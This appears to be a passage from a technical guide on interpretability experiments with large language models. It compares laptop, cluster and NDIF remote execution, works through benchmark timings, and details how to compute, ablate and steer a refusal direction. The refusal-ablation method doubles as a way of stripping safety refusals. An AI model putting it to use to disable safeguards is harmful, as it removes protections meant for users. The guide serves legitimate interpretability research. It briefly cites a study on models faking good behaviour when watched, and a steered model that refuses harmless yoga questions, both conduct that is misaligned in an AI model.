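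Older code needs checking even when it runs without errors. The paper and the April guide load models with the `LanguageModel` class, whereas the November documentation uses `TransformersModel`. The new name is easy to spot, but the format of a layer's output also changed, which is easier to miss. In the April guide, a GPT-2 layer returns a bundle of items, and `.output[0]` selects the activations for every prompt in the batch. In the November documentation, the layer returns the activations directly, so `.output[0]` selects only those for the first prompt. With a batch of 32 prompts, the old code would silently drop 31 of them. Printing the shape of each saved value would reveal the problem.

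### Other ways to run a large model

A researcher who can't or doesn't want to use NDIF has several alternatives, which differ in how much of the model they let the researcher access.

| Where the model runs | What the researcher can read and change | Who shares the loaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU node | Everything, including the stored weights | Nobody |
| University cluster | Everything, while the job lasts | Nobody |
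| NDIF | Activations, gradients and a copy of the parameters | Other researchers, in turn |
| Petals | The residual stream between layers, and the inside of any layer the researcher hosts | Other members of the network |
| Garcon | Anything the researcher's code can reach | Nobody |
| Ordinary inference API | The prompt and the returned text | All customers |

On a rented node, the researcher also controls the version of every library, which helps in a study that lasts a year. NNsight runs there without `remote=True` and can spread a model over the available GPUs, but making this fast takes more work. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that splits the model across one machine's GPUs, captures the output of each layer and of its attention and MLP parts in a single pass, and steers several layers while the model generates text. According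 to the paper, interpretability methods had been largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use of models above 10 billion parameters. This claim is too strong if it includes NDIF, on which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching in Llama 3.1 70B. It is more plausible if it is about speed, since NDIF has to gather split activations at each intervention.

A university cluster lends out whole machines for a fixed time. The researcher has to load the weights at the start of each job and finish before it ends. Clusters also restrict what users may install. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to run NDIF's software on a cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen, Germany, with eight AMD GPUs of 192 GB each. The cluster did not allow Docker, the packaging system that NDIF relies on, because Docker can give users administrator rights.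 The team had to rebuild the core services under another system and leave out the monitoring tools. Moving from Nvidia to AMD hardware was easier, because PyTorch handles most of the differences. The time limits remained a problem because the service is supposed to run continuously.

Petals splits a model across its users' computers, each of which holds some of the layers. The researcher's machine sends in the prompt's starting vectors and gets the final ones back. To change the residual stream after layer 40, it has to fetch the activations at that point, edit them and send them to the computer that holds layer 41. To change a single attention head inside layer 40, the researcher can run that layer on their own machine. The data transfers make Petals much slower than NDIF for interventions, though the two are about equally fast without interventions.

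Garcon, Anthropic's internal system for studying its own models, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe when several people share a copy of the model, so each Garcon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive for a large model. NDIF could share a copy safely because an intervention graph contains only recorded operations. That argument is weaker now that NNsight runs ordinary Python code. If the server also runs the code this way, it has to limit what the code may do.

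The paper includes vLLM, a widely used program for running open models quickly, among the ordinary inference services that give no access to activations. NNsight now has a version that works with vLLM, so researchers who run vLLM on their own machines can access the activations, though customers of a commercial service still can't.

### Which models NDIF offers, and to whom

The host of a shared service chooses which models it offers. At the end of 2024, researchers had to apply to a pilot programme to use Llama 3.1 405B on NDIF. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited testers for a system that swaps models in and out on request, and announced that users would later be able to load any model from Hugging Face. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF now advertises that users can load models on demand, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

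In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Presumably a hot model is ready for use and a warm one has to load first. NDIF's hardware requires some such arrangement. It had one node with eight H200 GPUs and about 1,130 GB of graphics memory, and six nodes with four smaller A40s each. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 takes about 670 GB even at 8 bits, so the H200 node can't hold both.

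The three Llama models on that list are base models. They are useful for comparing a model before and after training, but studying refusal requires the versions with "Instruct" in their names. The researcher can check the full list on NDIF's status page and may have to request an Instruct version.

Sources differ on who can use NDIF. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free key and describes all the models as open for public use. NDIF's page on the computing fabric says the publicly funded machines are limited to researchers and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for a separate probe-training tool called lmprobe, warns that NDIF admits only users based in the United States. A researcher outside the country would need to confirm eligibility with NDIF before planning a study around it. Some models also require the developer's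 permission. NNsight downloads the model's configuration file from Hugging Face, so someone who hasn't been granted access to a restricted model there can't use it on NDIF either.

NDIF is free because the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for it, with a grant that the listing service Granted AI puts at $9 million. The computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The service therefore depends on continued public funding and on a share of the center's computers. NDIF does not promise any level of uptime on its introductory pages.

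The computing centre at Friedrich-Alexander University (NHR@FAU), another academic host, offers researchers text-only access to open models. Under the terms in its *Request LLM API key & documentation*, the service may fail or end at any time without notice, and the centre may change the models as it sees fit. The centre has already had to switch off most of an extended set of models, and it tightened the limits on the university's own users when the groups that sponsor the service needed more capacity.

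### The European pilot

Heithoff and colleagues tested whether a small university could run such a service. They ran the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), which uses NDIF's software, at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. From 29 applicants, they chose 16 interpretability researchers in seven European countries, favouring people with expertise and a need for heavy computing. Access was free, and tutorials showed participants how to connect and run a first experiment.

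The server had eight A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model took five of them, an 8-billion-parameter version took two, and GPT-2 small took one. Models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small took a whole one even though it needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte. The team worked out how many GPUs each model needed by trial and error.

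Use grew slowly, then passed 700 requests on the busiest day in late June. Most requests succeeded, but some ended in errors and models sometimes froze. Models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed when the code tried to access shared parameters. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Participants asked for automatic retries after a lost connection, compressed downloads, and a way to switch models within a session. A comparison of a small and a large model would need that last feature.

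Participants who gave feedback rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half estimated that eDIF had saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person said more than 50%. The team acknowledges that few participants responded but doesn't say how many. The figures would fit six respondents, with three, two and one giving those answers. The time savings are also guesses, made without any timed comparison, by volunteers whom the team had selected for their interest.

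The pilot also provides less evidence about full-size models than its hardware suggests. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 small runs on any recent laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model runs on many. The pilot showed that a small institution can run a service like NDIF for six weeks with a modest number of users, but it barely tested whether researchers could use the service for sustained work on a 70-billion-parameter model.

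### Recording a remote experiment

A researcher can usually rerun a laptop experiment a year later with the same files, but a remote host may have replaced the model, the software and the machines by then. NDIF's hardware has already changed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues named the DeltaAI cluster as its main computing base, while NDIF's current pages describe nodes on a related system, Delta.

The hardware can affect results slightly. Splitting a calculation over eight GPUs instead of four changes the order in which they add numbers, and because they round after each addition, the order can change the total. The difference is normally tiny, but if "I" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word of a reply, it can determine whether the model refuses.

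A record that lets someone else repeat the work, or find out why they can't, should include:

- the model's full name on Hugging Face and the exact revision, because developers sometimes update files under the same name
- the precision at which the host ran the model, and any quantization method
- the versions of NNsight, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library, on the server as well as the laptop
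- the type and number of GPUs, and the date of each run
- the token numbers the model received, which capture changes to the chat template that the prompt text would not show
- the settings for generating text, including the random seed
- the complete code, with the shape of every saved value.

A researcher can store an intervention graph as a file and run it again later, but a graph stored in 2025 may need software from 2025 because NNsight's design has since changed. Keeping the code and a description of each step is a safer way to make an experiment repeatable.

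It also helps to run a few fixed prompts at the start and end of each day's remote work. If their activations change by more than rounding would explain, something on the server has changed. When NDIF has the same 8-billion-parameter model as the laptop, the researcher can run those prompts in both places. Close agreement would show that the remote software reads the intended layer and token, before the researcher relies on it for a model too large to check locally. The researcher should archive the activations behind any published result, since the host may no longer offer the model when someone asks to see them.

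## How long an experiment takes locally and remotely

An experiment's running time has five parts: loading the model, waiting in a queue, computing, moving the results and fixing errors in the code. If the code works on the $n$th attempt, the total is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{load}} + n\,(T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{transfer}} + T_{\text{fix}}).$$

On a laptop, computation takes most of the time because there is no queue and the results are already on the machine. On a cluster node, loading the model often takes longer than running the experiment. On NDIF, the model is usually already loaded and the GPUs are fast, so most of the time is spent waiting in the queue and downloading results, unless the method needs thousands of passes through the model.

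### Benchmarks of NNsight and NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a name-prediction task. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On a cluster node with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, NNsight loaded Llama 3.1 8B in about 6 seconds and patched it in about 0.34 seconds. Three other libraries patched it at almost the same speed. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, probably because it converts the weights.

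The team then compared the node with NDIF on OPT, an older family of models from Meta. All times are in seconds.

| Parameters | Node: load | Node: patch | Node: total | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
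| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 3.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 12.25 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

The paper concludes that remote execution is faster from about 3 billion parameters, although by these totals NDIF is already slightly faster at 1.3 billion. It also describes the time spent communicating with the server as roughly constant. That is fair for models of up to 30 billion parameters, for which NDIF adds between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to each patching run, but at 66 billion it adds 0.85 seconds.

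NDIF's advantage comes entirely from not having to load the model. Once the weights are in memory, the node patches faster than NDIF at every model size, so which is faster overall depends on how many runs follow each load. With Llama 3.1 8B, the node is 0.67 seconds faster per run and catches up by the ninth run. With Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load, it needs about 114 runs to catch up.

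Few researchers have a free node with four H100s, and the benchmark leaves out the hours a cluster can take to assign one. It also leaves out the first download of the weights, which at 60 megabytes per second takes about 4 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model, 39 minutes for 70 billion and almost 4 hours for 405 billion. But NDIF's set-up times apply only to a model that is already loaded. If NDIF has to load Llama 3.1 405B on request and loads it as fast as the node loaded the 70B model, the first user will wait about 4 minutes.

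The benchmark's "local" machine is a server whose GPUs are far faster than a laptop's, so a laptop user cannot use the crossover at 1 to 3 billion parameters to decide when to switch to NDIF.

### Laptop speeds

A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates a reply. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates. It has to generate a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory again for every token. Computing a refusal direction only requires processing prompts, so it avoids this slower step.

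Apple measured how quickly models read prompts on a MacBook Pro with an M5 chip, using MLX, its machine learning library. A 4-bit Qwen model with 14 billion parameters took under 10 seconds to read a prompt of 4,096 tokens and produce the first token of a reply. The previous chip, the M4, took about four times as long. Reading time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model should read at least 700 tokens per second on the M5 and 180 on the M4. At those speeds, reading 500 prompts of 200 tokens each would take a little over 2 minutes on the M5 and about 9 on the M4.

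For writing, memory sets a ceiling:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}.$$

*GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) measured writing speed on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip, which can read 273 gigabytes per second from memory. Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits takes up 4.7 gigabytes, all of which must be read for each token, so it can write at most 58 tokens per second. It wrote summaries at 46. Llama 3.2 3B wrote code at 91 tokens per second, against a maximum of about 137. The paper also reports 176 tokens per second for Llama on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. That would require reading 352 gigabytes per second, more than the chip can deliver, so the rates for short answers must be wrong. The paper's average speeds are also too high because they include these rates.

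These measurements agree reasonably well with Apple's figure of about 33 tokens per second for an optimised Llama 3.1 8B on the older M1 Max. At 16 bits, the same model would generate fewer than 10 tokens per second on the M5, which has a memory bandwidth of 153 gigabytes per second. Lower precision usually helps because there is less data to read from memory, but *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) found that a 2-bit model can be faster than a 1-bit one. Formats that store weights as entries in a lookup table were particularly slow.

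Software is the larger problem for interpretability. Kannan and colleagues used Ollama, a program for chatting with local models, and Apple used MLX, but NNsight and TransformerLens run on PyTorch, which performs poorly on Apple's GPUs. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues, 2025) compared five programs on a Mac Studio desktop with an M2 Ultra chip. With Qwen2.5 models, mostly the 3-billion-parameter version, MLX generated about 230 tokens per second and PyTorch 7 to 9. PyTorch also often failed on models of 3 billion parameters or more because it could not handle a tensor larger than 4 gigabytes.

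The study's exact numbers should be treated with some caution. For example, it gives the delay before Ollama's first token on a 100,000-token prompt as more than 50 seconds in one place and 2.1 seconds in another. Its figure for Ollama's writing speed, 20 to 40 tokens per second, is also well below what Kannan and colleagues measured with a model of similar size on a laptop. But the roughly 25-fold gap between MLX and PyTorch is too large to dismiss. The gap may be smaller for reading, where the software has fewer separate steps to manage, and newer versions of PyTorch may have narrowed it.

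A researcher with a Mac should therefore time one batch in PyTorch before planning a long experiment. If it is too slow, the researcher can write the experiment in MLX, which also computes gradients, but must then write the code that reads and changes activations. Using a smaller model is often easier. PyTorch works much better on a laptop with an Nvidia GPU, but those GPUs usually have less memory than a Mac.

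If MLX reaches the speeds Apple reports, an M5 laptop could process 32 sentences of 20 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model in just under a second. NDIF took 1.0 second to patch Llama 3.1 8B on sentences of roughly that length. So neither is clearly faster at that size, and a laptop with suitable software should be faster for smaller models, even without counting the time spent in NDIF's queue.

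### Moving activations

A remote experiment can spend far longer downloading results than computing them. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, each stored in two bytes. The residual stream for one token therefore takes

$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 4.13 \text{ MB}.$$

Suppose a researcher runs the same 500 prompts of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total. The download times below assume 60 megabytes per second, the network speed at which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals.

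| What the server returns | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 413 GB | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| One layer, every token | 3.3 GB | 55 seconds |
| Every layer, last token of each prompt | 2.1 GB | 34 seconds |
| Every layer, averaged over the last tokens | 4.1 MB | 0.07 seconds |
| One refusal score per prompt | 1 KB | negligible |

On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the first download would take more than 9 hours. The activations and the model would not fit together in the graphics memory of NDIF's largest node, so the researcher would have to split the job into batches. Users of Heithoff and colleagues' European pilot sometimes waited 30 minutes for activations to download, from much smaller models.

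Computing on the server and returning only summaries keeps downloads small. To compute a refusal direction, a session can do all the averaging and subtracting on the server, so the laptop downloads only one vector per layer, 4.1 megabytes in all.

Researchers can easily save too much by accident. The paper's patching example saves the model's whole output, which includes a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position in the prompt. For two short prompts, the output is small enough not to matter. For the 100,000 tokens in the example above, it is about 26 gigabytes and takes about 7 minutes to download, though the researcher probably wants only the scores for a few words at the last position.

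Downloading all the last-token activations, rather than only their average, takes 34 seconds and is sometimes worthwhile. An average can hide a few unusual prompts, and dropping prompts later requires running the model again. With all the activations on the laptop, a researcher can train probes, compare groups of prompts and look for outliers without returning to the queue.

### Waiting and fixing errors

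Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the queue by simulating 1 to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 words and asked for the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, as expected when the server runs one request at a time. Response times also became more variable.

The wait in a real queue depends on the length of the other requests as well as their number. NDIF designed its service for tasks that may take only a fraction of a second, but users can also train small components on it. A single 10-minute training run delays the next request far longer than twenty half-second requests, which take 10 seconds in total. The European pilot handled requests in order of arrival, so a quick test had to wait for any long job ahead of it.

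Each failed attempt adds another wait in the queue. If the wait is 5 minutes and the code works on the fifth attempt, the researcher waits 25 minutes for a result that takes 2 seconds to compute. On a laptop with the model already loaded, five attempts at a short experiment may take less than a minute, not counting time spent editing the code. NNsight's dry run catches some mistakes before they reach the queue, and a trial on the small model can catch many of the rest.

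### How the cost grows with the method

Reading activations takes one pass per prompt. Patching layers or attention heads one at a time takes one pass for each layer or head. Larger models have more layers and more heads per layer, so patching them takes more passes, and each pass takes longer.

The table below gives the number of patched passes for one batch of 32 short prompts. Its times assume that each pass takes as long as in the benchmark on the H100 node, which was 0.33 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.99 seconds for the 70B model.

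| Method | Passes, 8B | Time, 8B | Passes, 70B | Time, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one layer | 1 | 0.3 seconds | 1 | 2 seconds |
| Patch every layer in turn | 32 | 11 seconds | 80 | 2.7 minutes |
| Patch every head in turn | 1,024 | 5.7 minutes | 5,120 | 2.8 hours |

Patching every head takes about 30 times as long in the 70B model as in the smaller one, although the 70B model is only about nine times as large. With Nguyen and colleagues' 256 pairs of prompts, the 70B run would take nearly 23 hours. Llama 3.1 405B would take much longer, because it has 16,128 heads and each pass takes several times as long as in the 70B model. The 70B times assume a node with no other users, so they could be longer on a shared node.

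The layers-first approach avoids most of this work. In the 70B model, it would take 80 passes for the layers and 320 for the heads in the top five layers, or about 13 minutes per batch. It may miss a head in a layer whose parts cancel out, for example when one head promotes refusal and another suppresses it.

#### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component at once. It uses the gradient of the output measure $M$ to predict what would happen if the experimenter replaced an activation $h_S$ with $\tilde h_S$:

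$$s_S(x) \approx (h_S - \tilde h_S)^\top \nabla_{h_S} M.$$

The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts, plus a backward pass to compute the gradients. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes, however many heads the model has. By the benchmark's timings, that is about 8 seconds for the 70B model instead of 2.8 hours, although the gradients need extra memory.

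The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. It can be badly wrong when the two activations are far apart, or when the model is already so certain to refuse that a small change makes no difference. Researchers therefore use it to choose candidates, then actually patch the best 50 or so.

Downloads can cancel out some of the time saved. The sample code that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give for attribution patching downloads activations and gradients for every token, then selects the needed tokens on the laptop. For the residual stream at all 80 layers of the 70B model, with 32 prompts of 20 tokens, the download would be about 1.7 gigabytes and take 28 seconds. Selecting the last token on the server would cut this to 84 megabytes and 1.4 seconds. Multiplying the activations and gradients there too would leave only one number per layer to download for each prompt.

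#### Generating full answers

Generation adds a step for every token the model writes. On the M1 Max, at 33 tokens per second, 500 answers of 100 tokens would take about 25 minutes if the model wrote them one at a time. Repeating this with steering at each of the 32 layers would take more than 13 hours. Writing many answers in parallel is much faster because the chip fetches each weight once for the whole batch. The researcher can also compare the layers using only the probability that the reply starts with a refusal, which takes one pass per prompt, and then generate full answers only for the two or three most promising layers.

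#### Splitting up long remote jobs

A sweep that takes hours on a shared server should be split into several requests. As a single request, it would make everyone else wait, and a lost connection could waste all the work. Patching every head of the 70B model, for example, could be split into 80 sessions, one per layer, each taking about 2 minutes. Communication takes roughly 0.4 seconds per session, so splitting adds only half a minute in total, and a failure loses only one layer's work. However, each session has to wait in the queue, so when the server is busy, putting several layers in each session is a reasonable compromise.

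## Measuring refusal in the same way in both models

When a small model and a full-size one give different results, the difference may come from the models or from how the researcher measured them. The safest approach is to choose one procedure in advance and run it on both models, changing only the settings that depend on a model's size or format.

Most studies of refusal use some version of the procedure in Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The team began by looking for a refusal circuit with activation patching and attribution patching, according to its first account of the work, the 2024 blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. These methods gave the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight into refusal, so the team looked for a direction in the residual stream instead.

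### Choosing the requests

The procedure needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and 32 of each to choose the best one. They tested that direction on 100 other harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories such as fraud and malware, and on 100 other harmless ones. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions such as writing a Memorial Day speech.

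These two sets differ in topic as well as harm. If one contains a request for a computer virus and the other a request for a speech, the direction between them may partly separate computing from everything else. Pairing requests that share a topic and form reduces this problem, as with "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How do I get into my own email account?"

Matching can also remove too much. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found that, in one 2-billion-parameter model, topic-matched harmless requests gave a direction with no measurable effect on refusal, while unmatched requests gave one that did have an effect. A cautious researcher would compute one direction from matched pairs and another from unmatched requests, then test both on the same matched pairs.

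Both models need the same list of requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 directions for Qwen 1.8B Chat, each from 32 refused and 32 answered requests of one kind. Removing a direction stopped from 5.5% to 77% of the model's refusals, depending on which requests it was computed from. If the small and the large model had different lists, a gap like that could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

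Arditi and colleagues also dropped harmful requests that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. This sharpens the contrast, but it can leave each model with different requests. Using one model's filtered list for another doesn't solve this. In one test, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gave Llama and Qwen requests that Gemma had refused. The paper acknowledges that the results for Llama and Qwen are not before-and-after comparisons, because those models may not have refused all of the requests to begin with.

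With two models, the cleanest test set contains the harmful requests that both refuse and the harmless ones that both answer. The researcher should still report refusal rates on the full list of requests, because filtering removes the ones on which the models differ.

### Templates and baseline rates

Each model should receive the requests in its own chat template, because it learned to refuse in that format. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows how much the template can distort a comparison. It compared three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their base models to measure how training had changed their activations. When only the chat model received the template, the change seemed to spread over two to four times as many dimensions as when both models did.

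Within a single chat model, most of this effect cancels out. The same template surrounds every request, so subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones removes what the template adds to both.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues found that, with the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests under that prompt and to 79.9% without it. Both models should therefore have the same system prompt, or none.

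The researcher first records how often each unmodified model refuses the harmful requests and how often it refuses the harmless ones. Every later result is a change from these baseline rates.

### Computing the direction

For each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, the candidate refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \underset{\text{harmful}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; x_i^{(\ell)} \;-\; \underset{\text{harmless}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; x_i^{(\ell)},$$

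where $x$ is the residual stream. Researchers call this the difference-in-means method. Arditi and colleagues considered only the template's tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything.

Choosing where to measure is harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one direction at the end of the prompt and another from the average over the whole reasoning text. If only one of the two models reasons in this way, the end of the prompt is the only position they share.

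Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat r$. The scalar projection $\hat r^\top x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends in that direction.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, and the researcher had two requests of each kind.

| Request | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (6, 2, 5) | 8 |
| Harmful B | (2, 4, 5) | 6 |
| Harmless A | (3, 1, 4) | 5 |
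| Harmless B | (1, 3, 2) | 3 |

The harmful activations average (4, 3, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 2, 3), so $r$ = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The projection of harmless request A is (2×3 + 1×1 + 2×4)/3 = 5. On average, the harmful requests project to 7 and the harmless ones to 4. The gap of 3 equals the length of $r$.

Steering adds $r$ to the harmless activations. Request A becomes (5, 2, 6), with a projection of 8, and request B becomes (3, 4, 4), with a projection of 6. Both now lie as far along the direction as the harmful requests do.

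In its blog post, the team steered slightly differently, setting every harmless request to the harmful average. Both requests would then end up at 7, whereas adding $r$ keeps the difference between them. Either method works as a test, but a comparison of two models should use the same one for both.

### Testing the direction

The two causal tests are directional ablation, which removes each activation's component along $\hat r$, and steering, which here adds the full vector $r$. Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. They applied steering at every token but only at the layer where they had computed $r$.

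A model with 80 layers and five template tokens after the request has 400 candidate directions. Generating full replies for all of them would take far too long, so the team scored each candidate by the first token of the reply. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals, such as "I" for Llama 3, the score is the log-odds

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The log-odds of refusal are 0 when the probability of refusal, $P$, is 50%, and about 2.9 when $P$ is 95%. Each model family needs its own list of tokens.

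The team then chose the direction whose removal lowered this score most on the 32 harmful validation requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) below 0.1. The direction had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only stop the model from writing the word "I". The search took about an hour for the largest models.

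Both tests worked in all 13 models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, for example, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. When steered, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work has found exceptions and disputes the claim that refusal has only one direction. The team's own blog post calls "refusal direction" a convenient name and says the direction might represent harm or danger instead.

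### Random directions and other controls

Any large enough change to the activations can alter a model's behaviour, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length as $r$. In the three-number example, (2, −2, −1) also has a length of 3. Adding it to harmless request A gives (5, −1, 3), whose projection onto the refusal direction is still 5.

That vector is exactly perpendicular to $r$. In thousands of dimensions, unlike in three, almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to $r$ too. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a cosine of 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, as the formula predicts.

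The comparison needs several random directions, because some have an effect by chance. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses eight and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their effects. The tested direction's effect counts only if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from that mean. This test is much stricter than checking whether the effect differs from zero.

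The length of the added vector also matters. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding a vector in any of three random directions left refusal unchanged when the vector was no longer than the activation itself. At a greater length, one of the three directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers.

A random direction is a weak control for ablation because removing it barely changes the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically less than 2% of the activation's length, while the component along the refusal direction may be much larger. A fairer control would remove a direction with a component of about the same size, such as the difference between activations on harmless requests about cooking and about sport. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also used directions computed after shuffling the examples'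 labels, which keeps the data but removes the contrast between the groups.

A null result also needs a control. If ablating the refusal direction does nothing in the large model, the model may work differently, or the code may be changing the wrong layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of whether models fake good behaviour when watched, first checked whether this ablation changed behaviour at all. It raised compliance by 28.6 points in a Llama model but by only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B, so the paper drew no causal conclusion from its other interventions on Qwen3-32B.

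Because refusal is the behavior under study, the code for adding directions has to be checked on something else, such as a simple concept. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) computed directions for concepts such as Paris and measured whether adding them made words about Paris more likely than words about Tokyo. On average, concept directions worked in all the large models they tested, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. If a Paris direction changes the large model's output and the refusal direction does not, the code is probably sound and the null result for refusal is informative.

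### Held-out requests and coherent answers

A direction tends to look best on the requests that produced it, so the researcher should choose the layer and strength on one set of requests, then report results from another without further adjustment. Raj did this for seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effects held up well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the validation and test results.

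Side effects were less predictable. Raj chose steering strengths that did not seem to lower the score on any of three standard benchmarks by more than 1 percentage point. On new data, only 37.5% of these settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

Side effects can also distort the refusal rate. A crude scorer that looks for apologies will count a garbled reply as an answer. Arditi and colleagues checked for such damage by measuring how well the changed model predicted replies that the original had written. In Llama 3 8B, the average loss rose only from 0.195 to 0.213 after ablation. Across the 13 models, scores on most general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average.

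The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, so the drop may reflect the change in refusal more than general damage. Reading 20 or 30 replies from each condition is a useful check on all these numbers.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method is fast and gives the same result every time, but they describe several ways it fails. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one model explained that the Earth is round, which counted as compliance. Another said it could not help but then helped anyway, which counted as a refusal. The team therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

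*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared scoring methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. A model trained to recognise refusals was right 90.0% of the time, about as often as two people agreed.

Phrase matching is more accurate when refusals are formulaic. In Nakamura's study, a list of 15 keywords agreed completely with an AI judge on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. This uneven accuracy is worse than a constant error when comparing two models. Suppose both models refuse 90 of 100 requests, but the small model's refusals always contain "I cannot" and the large model often refuses by changing the subject. A list that catches all of the small model's refusals and 56% of the large model's would give rates of 90% and about 50%.

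AI judges also make mistakes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 replies. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges that agreed with each other matched a human's labels on 81 of 89 replies, from a sample that deliberately favoured hard cases. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled as a refusal what the human had labelled as compliance.

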